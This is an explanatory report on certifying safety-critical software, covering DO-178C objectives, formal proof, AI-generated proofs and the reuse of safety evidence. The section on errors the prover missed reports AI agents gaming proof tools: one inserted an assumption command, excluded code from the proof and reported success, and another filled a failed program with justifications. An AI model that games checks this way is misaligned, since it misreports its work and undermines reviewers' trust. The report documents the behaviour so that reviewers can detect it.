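In an industry survey described in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many developers said that MC/DC was difficult to achieve and exorbitantly expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen attribute some of the difficulty to a lack of information about how to do it. The survey recorded opinions, and some developers may have blamed MC/DC for the cost of writing detailed requirements, which they needed anyway.

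Manufacturers don't publish their internal data, so outsiders can't calculate how much time a team saves by working to level C instead of level A. The saving is probably large, since the objectives let a level C team skip MC/DC and most of the independent checks.

### The accident record

The main argument for the guidance is aircraft software's very good safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Moy and Ledinot claim more narrowly that since 1992 no deaths have resulted from software that failed to implement its requirements. The 737 MAX crashes made Rushby's claim hard to defend, but they are consistent with Moy and Ledinot's, since Bloomfield and Rushby attribute those crashes, like all modern aircraft failures, to mistakes in the requirements.

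There have also been close calls. Aviation Today's *Product Focus Software* (2010) describes a Boeing 777 that made manoeuvres its pilots had not commanded. The pilots regained control, and the FAA later ordered all operators of the 777 to install new software. Rushby counts one accident with serious injuries and several incidents that involved software. Since this software had flown for far less than a billion hours, he suggests that recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. That is about a hundred times the rate authorities allow for catastrophic failures, though not all of these failures were catastrophic.

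There is a further difficulty in explaining the record. Authorities set limits on how often a system may fail, while the objectives concern whether the software is correct. It isn't obvious why more checks for correctness should produce a particular failure rate. Rushby's answer starts from the possibility that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Let p be the probability that the program is imperfect, and q the probability that an imperfect program fails on a given use. Then

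probability of failure ≤ p × q

More checking can lower the expected rate of failure by making p smaller. Nuclear regulators assume that p is 1 and require enough testing to show that q is below one in a thousand. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If they accepted that careful development had reduced p to one in ten, they could allow a q of one in a hundred, which would take only about 300 tests.

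Aviation authorities, by contrast, assume that an imperfect program will fail (q = 1) and rely entirely on p. To reach one failure in a billion hours, the chance that level A software is imperfect would then have to be about one in a billion. Rushby doubts that any process is so reliable. He points out that manufacturers also test the complete aircraft extensively, though they claim no credit for it under the guidance, and that this testing may keep q below one in a thousand. For a failure rate of one in ten million, the guidance would then need to deliver a p of only about one in ten thousand. This rough calculation shows how a good record could make the objectives seem more effective than they are.

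### What the record cannot prove

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, go further and find little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work at all. They argue that an authority relying on an untested standard is running an experiment in which developers build the software first and learn later whether it is safe. Nobody has planned this experiment or collected the data needed to draw a conclusion from it.

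A good safety record under DO-178C doesn't show that the guidance makes software safe, because careful companies might both follow the guidance and build safe software for other reasons. Some participants in a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought that the best teams would keep building safe software without any standard. Rushby lists several other possible causes of the record, including the long experience of the few companies in the business, thorough accident investigations and slow changes in aircraft design. He worries that some of these causes are weakening as manufacturers outsource software to firms without the same safety culture.

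Even if this objection holds, the guidance may still be useful. A standard may keep incompetent firms out of the market, and it gives an authority grounds to refuse a bad product. But if nobody knows which of the 71 objectives prevent accidents, certification is harder to speed up, because nobody can safely choose which ones to drop. Graydon and Holloway warn that even a change that looks harmless could remove whatever has been keeping aircraft safe.

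Rushby finds that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. This suggests that the checks on code work well and that adding more would prevent few accidents. The weak point seems to be the step from system requirements to high-level software requirements, where software engineers can misunderstand what the aircraft needs. DO-178C includes a check of this step but leaves the safety analysis to other guidance.

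As one remedy, Rushby suggests a simple monitor that checks for violations of the system's safety requirements during flight. If it detects one, other systems ignore the faulty program's output. The aircraft loses a function, which is usually less dangerous than a malfunction. Because the monitor is simple, engineers have a better chance of making it perfect than of perfecting the program it checks.

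### Three properties instead of 71 objectives

In 2016 a group brought together by the FAA proposed a different basis for approval. Its members tried to reduce the existing objectives for software and hardware to a few general statements. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, set out the resulting three "overarching properties":

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, given what its users, the safety assessment and the regulations require.
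- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A manufacturer would argue that its product has all three, and could choose evidence that suits the product. In the NASA example, it might prove the logic of the time-storing rule mathematically instead of measuring coverage. The manufacturer could still vary the amount of evidence with the danger. In one case study, engineers wrote arguments for an auxiliary power unit's control system at both level A and level D.

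This freedom could save time on new kinds of technology that the objectives don't fit, but it could also make review slower. An FAA reviewer can check a conventional project against a familiar list, but must judge each custom argument afresh. The group tried to write criteria for those judgements in 2017 and 2018, but case studies exposed deficiencies in that approach, and in 2019 it published the properties without the criteria. Rushby is also concerned that few experts may examine a safety argument written for a single product, whereas many scrutinise a shared standard. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

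The properties are not yet an official alternative to the objectives. Holloway stresses in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that even his detailed explanation of them is not official guidance. In reply to critics who find the properties too abstract, Daw and Holloway point to more than a dozen case studies. These show that engineers can construct arguments that a product has the properties, but don't compare the failure rates of the resulting products with those of conventional ones.

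The intent property gives requirements the emphasis the accident record suggests they need. However, the group assumed that the people who commission a product know what they want from it, and it left safety assessment outside the three properties. If the assessors miss a hazard, a manufacturer could demonstrate all three properties and still build a dangerous aircraft.

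## Formal proof in place of testing

Engineers who follow DO-178C run many tests, each of which checks the program on only one set of inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. When the program changes, a computer can check the proof again, often with little human help. For decades proofs cost too much for most software because experts had to write large parts of them by hand. AI models now write them for a small fraction of that cost, but people still have to state exactly what the program should do.

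### Specifications and contracts

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Formal verification needs a specification in a mathematical language, so that a computer can check the program against it. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne (2019) separates formal specification, the study of how to write such statements, from formal verification, the study of how to prove that code or an abstract design is correct.

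The specification for a single function in a program is usually a contract. A contract has a precondition, which must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition, which will then be true of the output. Moy and Ledinot trace the idea to the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare, who introduced it in 1969.

adacovex's *Proving and writing SPARK proofs*, the manual of a tool for the programming language SPARK, gives a short example. A function called Clamp takes a number, Value, and keeps it within the limits Lo and Hi. An aircraft could use such a function to stop a command from moving a control surface too far. Its contract is:

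- Precondition: Lo ≤ Hi
- Postcondition: Lo ≤ result ≤ Hi

A programmer might write the function like this:

```
if Value < Lo then return Lo
else if Value > Hi then return Hi
else return Value
```

The program can take three paths, and a proof has to deal with each of them.

- If Value is below Lo, the function returns Lo. The precondition guarantees that Lo is not above Hi, so the result is within the limits.
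- If Value is above Hi, the function returns Hi, which by the same precondition is not below Lo.
- Otherwise Value is neither below Lo nor above Hi, and the function returns it unchanged.

The postcondition therefore holds for all inputs that meet the precondition. If the three inputs are 32-bit integers, they have about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 2.5 trillion years to try them all.

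The proof depends on the precondition. With Lo = 10, Hi = 0 and Value = 5, the function returns 10, which is above the upper limit. Engineers must therefore prove that every part of the program that calls Clamp supplies the limits in the right order. This lets them prove a large program one function at a time, relying on the contracts of other functions instead of reading their code.

However, this contract is weak. A function that always returned Lo would also satisfy it, but a pilot could not steer with that function. A complete contract would require the result to be Lo if Value is below Lo, Hi if Value is above Hi, and Value otherwise.

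### Three ways to find a proof

The argument about Clamp is a deductive proof. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes how a tool automates this kind of proof. The tool works backwards through the code from the postcondition and calculates what must be true for the postcondition to hold. This produces a list of statements, often called proof obligations, which a theorem prover then tries to prove. Generating the list is fully automatic, but proving the statements usually requires help from an engineer. If the code contains a loop, for instance, someone may have to supply a statement that stays true on every pass through it.

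Model checking suits systems that move from one state to another. A model checker starts from the initial state and visits every state the system can reach. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) uses the example of traffic lights. An engineer might require that no state has more than one green light, or that a certain light turns yellow in at least one later state. If a requirement fails, the tool can show the steps that led to the failure. The main obstacle is the number of states. Twenty on/off switches have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion.

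In abstract interpretation, a tool replaces exact values with approximations, such as ranges. Suppose a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 10, and a program divides by x + (10 − x). Each term lies between 0 and 10, so a tool that tracks only ranges puts the sum between 0 and 20 and warns of a possible division by zero, even though the sum is always 10. The tool can raise false alarms like this one, but it can't miss an error of the kind it covers, because its approximation includes everything the program can do.

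Such a tool is useless in practice if it raises too many false alarms. Souyris and colleagues report that the tool Astrée analysed programs of 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms, but only after its developers had specialised it for one family of control programs. Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside a list. These are wrong in any program, so nobody has to write a contract to rule them out.

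### What DO-333 allows

Under DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, engineers could add proofs to the prescribed tests but had no general permission to leave the tests out. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, gives that permission. A manufacturer may use proof for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many. It can prove that the code meets a requirement under normal conditions and that the code copes with abnormal inputs.

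A manufacturer that replaces tests with proofs can't measure structural coverage, so it needs another way to find the gaps and unnecessary code that coverage would reveal. As Moy and Ledinot explain, DO-333 sets four activities for this purpose. For Clamp, they would work as follows:

- **Cover.** Engineers prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proof. They would have to show that Lo never exceeds Hi in the rest of the program.
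- **Complete.** They check that the requirements specify an output for every input. The three cases of the complete contract do this. The weak contract doesn't, because it allows any result between the limits.
- **Dataflow.** They show that the output depends only on the inputs it should depend on. If Clamp also used the cabin temperature, this check would reveal it.
- **Extraneous.** They look for code that no requirement calls for, such as a branch that no input can reach. DO-333 requires a review or some other non-formal analysis here, because any practical proof tool would miss some of this code.

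The second activity finds gaps in existing requirements. It can't find a requirement that nobody thought of, and Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods offer no general way to do so.

Engineers mostly prove properties of source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled object code. Tests run the object code, so they can also catch errors the compiler introduces. A manufacturer that drops those tests must show that what it proved about the source code also holds for the object code, for example by tracing one to the other. It must still test the software together with the hardware.

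### Why the tool needs qualification

If engineers skip a test because a tool has reported a proof, a fault in the tool could let a dangerous program onto an aircraft. DO-178C therefore requires a manufacturer to qualify any tool that replaces or reduces required work if nobody checks the tool's output. This means collecting evidence that the tool does what the engineers rely on it to do. The requirements are stricter for a tool that could put an error into the program than for one that could only fail to find an error. According to Moy and Ledinot, qualifying a compiler takes so much effort that manufacturers usually check its output instead. Airbus did qualify its first proof tool, Caveat, and two tools that calculate how much time and memory a program can need.

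Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean reduce how much software people have to trust, because they separate finding a proof from checking it. Any person or program can propose a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects bad proofs. An engineer can therefore accept a proof from an AI model that nobody has qualified, as long as the kernel is sound and the proof is of the right statement.

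### Airbus and Dassault

Since 2002, Airbus has used proof instead of some unit tests, which check one function at a time. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of each function as a formal contract. A programmer then writes the function in C, and Caveat tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract. Airbus calls this unit proof and has used it for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A400M military transport and the A350. DO-178B did not provide for it, so Airbus first had to get the authorities to accept it as an alternative method.

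Unit proof left much of the testing in place. Airbus writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still tests whether the functions work together. It also tests timing and hardware. Souyris and colleagues note that unit proof can miss the error when a programmer misunderstands what another function does and calls it for the wrong purpose. Airbus also has to analyse the compiler's output. Moy and Ledinot report that even with this extra work, unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, particularly during software maintenance.

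Dassault-Aviation, which makes the Falcon business jets, wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could break any of a few hundred assumptions in its flight control software, for instance that a number stays within a certain range. Checking this by hand had taken engineers about one person-month per release. From 2004 the company experimented with automating the analysis. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assumptions, and deductive proof dealt with the rest.

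An expert needed about a person-month to set up the proof, so Dassault saved no time on the first release. On later releases, the ordinary verification team could rerun the analysis without the expert, unless the algorithms had changed substantially. This saved about one person-month per release. Over ten releases, the manual method would have taken about ten person-months, and the proof about one plus the time for updates.

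Engineers can also rerun old tests, which limits this advantage. But after a change they may have to write new tests and repeat the coverage analysis, while a proof tool generates the new proof obligations automatically. The Airbus and Dassault results both come from people who promoted the method, and Airbus published no figures for hours. Dassault's proof also replaced a manual analysis, so its saving is weak evidence of how much testing a proof can replace.

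### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

The best-known large proof concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. If the microkernel works correctly, a faulty program can't damage other programs, the same protection that partitioning gives on an aircraft's shared computer. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of an article by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and that its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is about two lines of C verified per person per working day.

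Klein, Andronick and colleagues, who led the seL4 project, estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the proof cost less than full high-assurance certification by traditional methods, but about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. If their own estimate is right, proof by hand saved money only on software for which an authority would otherwise have demanded the most thorough evidence.

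The researchers proved that everything the seL4 kernel does agrees with an abstract specification, and later extended the proof down to the machine code, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. They also proved that the specification has certain security properties, for example that a program can't change data without permission. Security testers attacked an unmanned Boeing helicopter whose mission computer ran on seL4. They started with full control of a Linux system on that computer but could not break out to affect the helicopter. The same team had broken into earlier versions of the programme's test vehicles.

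The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware matches its model, which leaves out the processor's caches and the machine's startup. Klein and colleagues reply that testing also relies on assumptions, above all that the test inputs resemble real ones. Even tests with the coverage required for level A software could miss some errors in a kernel's memory management, because those errors come from wrong data rather than an untested path through the code.

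CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the object code it produces behaves as the source code requires, so anything an engineer proves about the source code's behavior also holds for the object code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale formal verification. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, but they don't have to be redone for each program its users compile.

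CompCert also offers rare evidence that proof removes errors in practice. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah gave randomly generated programs to CompCert and ten other C compilers. Every compiler produced wrong code for some programs, but CompCert's errors were all in parts that its proof did not cover at the time.

### Driverless metros and cloud services

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers begin with an abstract specification, refine it in steps until it is detailed enough to translate into code, and prove at each step that the new version agrees with the previous one. The software had about 86,000 lines of code and nearly 28,000 proof obligations. The team left out unit tests for the proved part, and later testing found no errors in it. Other driverless lines, including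 the shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, have used the same method.

Trains suit formal proof because engineers can state the main safety requirements precisely. Two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, and the doors must stay closed while a train is moving. Writing down everything a pilot might need from a flight control system is much harder.

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage, has used formal methods since 2011, at first to check designs. Its engineers described systems in the specification language TLA+ and used a model checker to explore the systems' behaviour. In the database DynamoDB, they found an error that appeared only after a sequence of 35 steps, which testers would have been very unlikely to try. New users could get useful results after two or three weeks of learning. However, Wayne warns that a programmer can still implement a correct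 design incorrectly.

Amazon also proves properties of code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) cites Amazon's continuous proofs of s2n, a library that encrypts internet connections. The company's computers recheck these proofs whenever a programmer changes the code. Dassault gained from repeating a proof with each release, and a company that changes its code daily can repeat one far more often.

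### What AI changed

Writing proofs took so much work that formal verification was limited to a small number of critical programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code, and that large ones often took experts years. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models would change this. He wrote that their fabrications do little harm here because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

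At first the models needed close guidance. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an employee of the formal methods company Galois, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the project. During 2026 the models took over much more of the work.

Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, including encryption and secure messaging. The agents repeatedly wrote code and contracts, ran the proof tool, and used its error messages to correct their work. The tool proved 49,280 proof obligations for about 78,000 lines of code, though about a tenth of the obligations came from a program written by a human.

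Philipp estimates, based on one encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, that this took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable work by hand. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and prove a similar version, while the supervisor of the AI agents spent about six hours. That is a factor of 40, which falls to about 20 after including the time spent reviewing the results and writing reusable instructions for the agents. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. For most of the software, including FrodoKEM, the agents proved only that the code was free of run-time errors. They also proved that a few simpler parts, such as the hash functions and the AES cipher, computed the right results.

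*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a larger test, in which the two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, an operating system kernel for teaching. Xv6 is close to seL4 in size, so comparing the two projects gives a rough idea of how much the cost of verification has fallen.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
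| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 1.3 million lines, excluding automatically generated ones |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 190 |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years | Two researchers over 102 days |

If both researchers worked on it full-time, they spent less than seven person-months, or about 1/27 as much effort per line as the seL4 team. They also paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of some cloud computers. AI does not account for the whole reduction in effort, since the researchers could build on proof techniques that did not exist when the seL4 team began. The proofs also cover different things. The xv6 proof includes starting up the machine, which the seL4 proof leaves out, but only the later seL4 proofs show that one program can't read another's secrets.

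The xv6 proof is much longer than one a human team would have written, but nobody has to read it, because Rocq checks it. The researchers focused on the overall plan. They typed 6,058 instructions, totalling about three times the length of their paper, and the longer ones told the agents which abstractions to use. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 software projects, suggests the same division of labour, because it found that AI agents were good enough at individual proofs but struggled to organise a whole project.

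Kaashoek and Zeldovich also measured how much work it took to repeat the proof. They updated it 26 times for new versions of xv6. Almost any change to the source moves code to different addresses, which affects every proof that mentions an address. In the 25 cases with complete records, the agents needed a median of 35 minutes and two instructions. The slowest update took 12 hours because the new version added a check and the specification also had to change. Together, the 25 updates took 1.8% of the agents' total working time.

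Anthropic tried the approach on software already in wide use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers worked with a company called Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers converted the fuzzing tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Where a test showed that the program didn't crash on one input, Claude had to prove that it wouldn't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

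Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a dangerous one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The proofs guarantee only that the libraries won't crash, so the libraries can still give wrong answers. The guarantee also covers only 239 specified entry points and a model of one kind of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

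A single proof now costs very little when the specification already exists. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents proved every theorem in a benchmark of programming problems, at a median of three minutes and about one dollar each. The developers, who verify software for customers, don't yet know how well this result carries over to specifications they have to write from scratch. AI has also sped up much longer proofs in mathematics. In 2024 mathematicians began a multi-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude did it in 11 days.

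At these prices, a company may no longer need many releases to recover the cost of a first proof. Dassault's setup took an expert a month. If an AI agent can do most of that kind of work in a day, proof could save time even on the first release.

### Errors that the prover missed

Philipp's software contained defects even though the tool had proved every obligation. FrodoKEM has several versions of different strength, and the agent wrote a routine that was correct only for the weakest. The proof covered run-time errors, and the routine had none. The routine also passed the official test values for the weakest version, and only the test values for the stronger versions revealed the mistake.

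Another defect was in a program for SSH, a standard for secure remote access. The two computers must each calculate the same secret keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. Nobody had specified the order, so the tool could not check it. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independently written SSH program, the connection started normally but the first encrypted message failed. If Philipp had tested the program only against a copy of itself, both sides would have made the same mistake and the test would have passed.

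This kind of proof does not cover some properties. An encryption program can compute the right result and still leak its key because it takes slightly longer with some keys than with others. Philipp used a separate tool to measure the timing.

AI agents also cheated. In an early attempt, an agent that couldn't prove some obligations inserted a command that makes the tool assume they are true, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp prohibited using the command for that purpose. The agent then excluded many parts of the code from the proof. Philipp couldn't prohibit this completely, because some code, such as network handling, has to stay outside the proof. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, describes an agent that failed to prove a program and filled it with justifications for the failed checks.

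A reviewer who knows about this behaviour can look for it. Rocq can list every assumption behind a theorem, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich used this feature to confirm that their theorem relied on only three, all standard or expected. For SPARK programs, a certifier would need a similar list of assumptions, justified checks and excluded code, because the number of proved obligations alone doesn't show whether the agent solved the difficult ones or removed them.

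*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes how a proof can be valid but worthless even without cheating. If a programmer gives a function no postcondition, the tool has almost nothing to prove. An automatic check can detect that omission. But the postcondition may also refer to a condition that is always true, or to one that doesn't match what the users need. The check can't detect either problem, so someone has to read and understand the specification.

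### Does proof only move the difficulty?

Critics object that formal verification moves the difficult part of the work from the code to the specification, and people in the field largely agree. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing specifications, models and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. The objection is serious because nearly all failures of flight software, including that of MCAS, came from bad requirements.

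But testers need a specification too, because an engineer can't test Clamp without knowing what it should return. A proof that replaces such tests relies on the same requirement but checks it for all inputs instead of a few. The objection is stronger for tests that can reveal a requirement nobody had written down, such as a trial with real pilots or a connection to a program that somebody else wrote. A manufacturer that dropped these tests would save time but lose its best chance of finding the more dangerous kind of error.

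How much work a specification takes depends on what people want to prove. The absence of crashes means the same for every program, so Anthropic could generate its specifications from existing tests. A full account of what a program should do is much longer. The main theorem about xv6 relies on 4,627 lines of definitions, about 70% of the length of the kernel, and a standard processor model of about 21,000 lines. People can reuse the processor model for other programs. Reading a few thousand lines of definitions is also far quicker than reading over a million lines of proof, but a reviewer who misunderstands a line of the definitions may misunderstand what the theorem guarantees.

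Engineers can also test the models a proof relies on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on their hardware model and on three reference implementations, and found 35 discrepancies. This moves some of the testing from the program to the proof's assumptions, which can still save time because the program changes often and the hardware model rarely does.

Writing a specification can expose mistakes. In xv6, a program can stop another by giving its process number. While specifying this command, the researchers found that giving the number zero would mark an unused entry in the kernel's process list for stopping, so a later program assigned that entry would stop as soon as it started. The kernel's internal rules allowed this, and the error became obvious only when the researchers tried to state what the command should do.

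Philipp suggests that standards bodies should also publish their technical standards as formal specifications. Many companies could then check their products against the same text, and experts would examine it more closely than one company's private version. With a formal version of the SSH standard, the swapped values would have made the proof fail. Formal standards would work for encryption and communication, where written standards already define the right behaviour. They would help less with a new aircraft function like MCAS, for which no standard existed.

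Buyers and authorities also have to find out what a claim of verification covers. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method, but notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems described this way can still have bugs. In October 2025, Succinct announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. Gunton later reported on an Ethereum Foundation website that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. The work also had known limitations, and reviewers had since found further, previously unknown gaps.

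## Reusing the safety evidence of an earlier product

A computer can rerun the proof of a program's safety after the program changes, but a five-year drug trial can't be repeated quickly. Companies that have changed a product, or built a similar one, therefore often ask the regulator to accept evidence about the earlier product. This can save years of work, but it can also let a dangerous product through if the two products, or the conditions they are used in, differ in a way that affects safety.

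### The argument for reuse

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Product A has property P, such as a low rate of failure.
2. Product B resembles A in every respect on which P depends.
3. B works in the same conditions as A.
4. Therefore B also has P.

Safety evidence from an earlier product can apply to a new one even if the two differ. If a manufacturer paints a pump a different colour, the old pressure tests still apply. If it replaces a steel seal with a rubber one, the tests may still apply for cold water but not for hot. To tell which differences matter, engineers have to know why the first pump was safe, and they can't learn that from a clean test record. Reuse saves time when checking whether those reasons still apply takes less work than testing the new product from the start.

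### Software for more than one aircraft

Many aircraft can use the same operating system or communication software. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) explains how a supplier can reuse the evidence for such software. Before then, suppliers had no procedure for transferring accepted data directly from one company's project to another's, and many repeated the work each time. The guidance refers to DO-178B, an older version of the aviation software standard.

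The supplier states whether its evidence satisfies each DO-178B objective fully, partly or not at all. It also lists the work left for the aircraft's manufacturer and the assumptions it has made, for example that the manufacturer will use the same compiler with the same settings. A manufacturer that breaks an assumption loses the credit for any objective that depends on it. Once the FAA has certified the first product containing the component, it sends the supplier an acceptance letter. Later projects can use the component without another FAA review of its data, as long as they don't change the component, stay within the limits in the letter and raise no new concerns.

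Each new manufacturer still has to test whatever depends on its own aircraft, including timing, memory use and how the component works with the hardware. It must also check whether the component has caused safety problems in service. The FAA stresses that accepting a component in one project does not approve it in any other. The first project usually takes more effort than it would without reuse, so the savings start with the second project.

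### Changing an approved aircraft

When engineers change approved software, they do a change impact analysis to find out which evidence they can keep. They follow the links between requirements, code and tests, and look for other programs that share the same data, memory or processor time. Suppose a program that stores a list of the times when a unit was idle must now store 200 entries instead of 100. The engineers would repeat the tests of storage and memory use, but could keep the results of the tests that check when the program records a time. If they overlooked another program that reads the list, they would keep evidence that no longer applied.

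US regulations apply a similar idea to whole aircraft. A manufacturer that changes an approved type must generally meet the safety rules in force when it applies for approval of the change. It may use older rules for changes that are not significant, for areas the change doesn't affect, or where the newer rules would add little safety or be impractical to meet. A change is significant if, for example, it alters the aircraft's general configuration or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

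Derivative aircraft save manufacturers design and certification work, and airlines save on training and spare parts. But the manufacturer must decide early which areas a change affects, before it has finished the analysis that might show the change affects other areas too. The larger engines on the 737 MAX, a derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, affected the flight controls and the pilots' training.

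### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996, veered off course after about 37 seconds and broke up. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to guidance software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The software measured the rocket's position and movement. One part aligned the sensors before launch and had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This allowed a countdown interrupted in its last seconds to resume without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

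On Ariane 5, horizontal speed built up five times as fast as on Ariane 4. A number related to that speed became too large for the 16 bits the program had reserved for it, which could hold values only up to 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They had reasoned that the other three could not get that high. The backup computer shut down first, and the main one, which ran identical software, followed a fraction of a second later. The rocket's central computer then treated an error message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

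An almost identical version of the software had worked on Ariane 4, but the argument for reuse failed because the conditions had changed. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the software's specification, so nobody tested the software on it. Engineers also used a substitute for the guidance units in simulations of the complete flight, partly because they considered the units already qualified. Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated sensor signals would have exposed the fault. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million.

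The Ariane 5 inquiry recommended that engineers state all restrictions on the use of equipment and check the assumptions in its software against them. A stated limit on horizontal speed would have given engineers a reason to compare it with Ariane 5's trajectory. The FAA's later guidance on reusable components requires similar steps.

### Generic drugs

The maker of a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the trials that showed the original drug was safe and effective. It must use the same active ingredient in the same strength and form, and show that the body absorbs a similar amount of it at a similar rate. Investigators typically give both products to a few dozen healthy volunteers at different times, then measure the drug in their blood over several hours or days. Such a study can take weeks, while the original trials may have taken years.

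For each volunteer, the investigators calculate the peak concentration and the total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration over time. They then estimate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's for each measure. The products are bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for each ratio lies entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, since if one product delivers 80% as much as another, the second delivers 125% as much as the first.

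Generics that meet this rule typically differ from the original drug by much less than 20%. When FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 bioequivalence studies in 2009, they found an average difference in total exposure of about 3.6%. The rule is strict because the whole interval must fall within the limits. A generic with an estimated ratio of 95% and an interval from 88% to 103% passes, but one with a ratio of 90% and an interval from 79% to 102% fails, even though its estimate is well inside the limits. A company can narrow the interval by testing more volunteers, but a product whose true ratio is close to a limit will usually still fail.

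Blood concentration serves here as a surrogate for benefit and harm, and it is much more reliable than most surrogates because the active molecule is the same and usually reaches its target through the blood. This reasoning is weaker for inhalers and skin creams, which act before much of the drug enters the blood, so regulators ask for other evidence. They also set tighter limits for drugs such as warfarin, where a small difference in dose can be dangerous.

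### Influenza vaccines and drug platforms

Influenza viruses change so quickly that manufacturers update their vaccines almost every year. In February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter, and doctors need the doses by autumn. A trial of how well the updated vaccine prevents illness would end after the season the vaccine was meant for. The FDA therefore treats a new strain as a change to an existing licence and doesn't require such a trial if the manufacturer keeps the same production process.

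Evidence about common side effects from earlier flu vaccines usually applies to a new season's vaccine, because the dose and the other ingredients stay the same. Evidence about protection is less reusable, since protection also depends on how closely the vaccine's strains match the viruses that spread that winter. US health officials estimated that vaccination reduced the risk of flu severe enough to need a doctor by 60% in the 2010–11 season, but by only 19% in 2014–15. Evidence from an earlier product can therefore support a claim about a new product's safety without supporting one about its effectiveness.

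Congress extended this kind of reuse in 2022 by creating a designation for platform technologies, which are well-understood components or methods that several drugs share, such as the fatty particle that carries genetic instructions in an mRNA vaccine. FDA's draft guidance *Platform Technology Designation Program for Drug Development* (2024) sets three conditions. An approved drug must already use the technology, early evidence must show that other drugs could use it without harm to their quality or safety, and reuse must be likely to make development and review significantly more efficient.

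The company can then use some of the earlier drug's data on shelf life, manufacturing or toxicity in place of new tests. It must explain how the products differ and how those differences could make the old data misleading. The FDA expects the relevant structure to differ minimally and the manufacturing to be nearly identical, generally at the same site. The designation doesn't entitle a drug to priority review or remove the need to show that it works.

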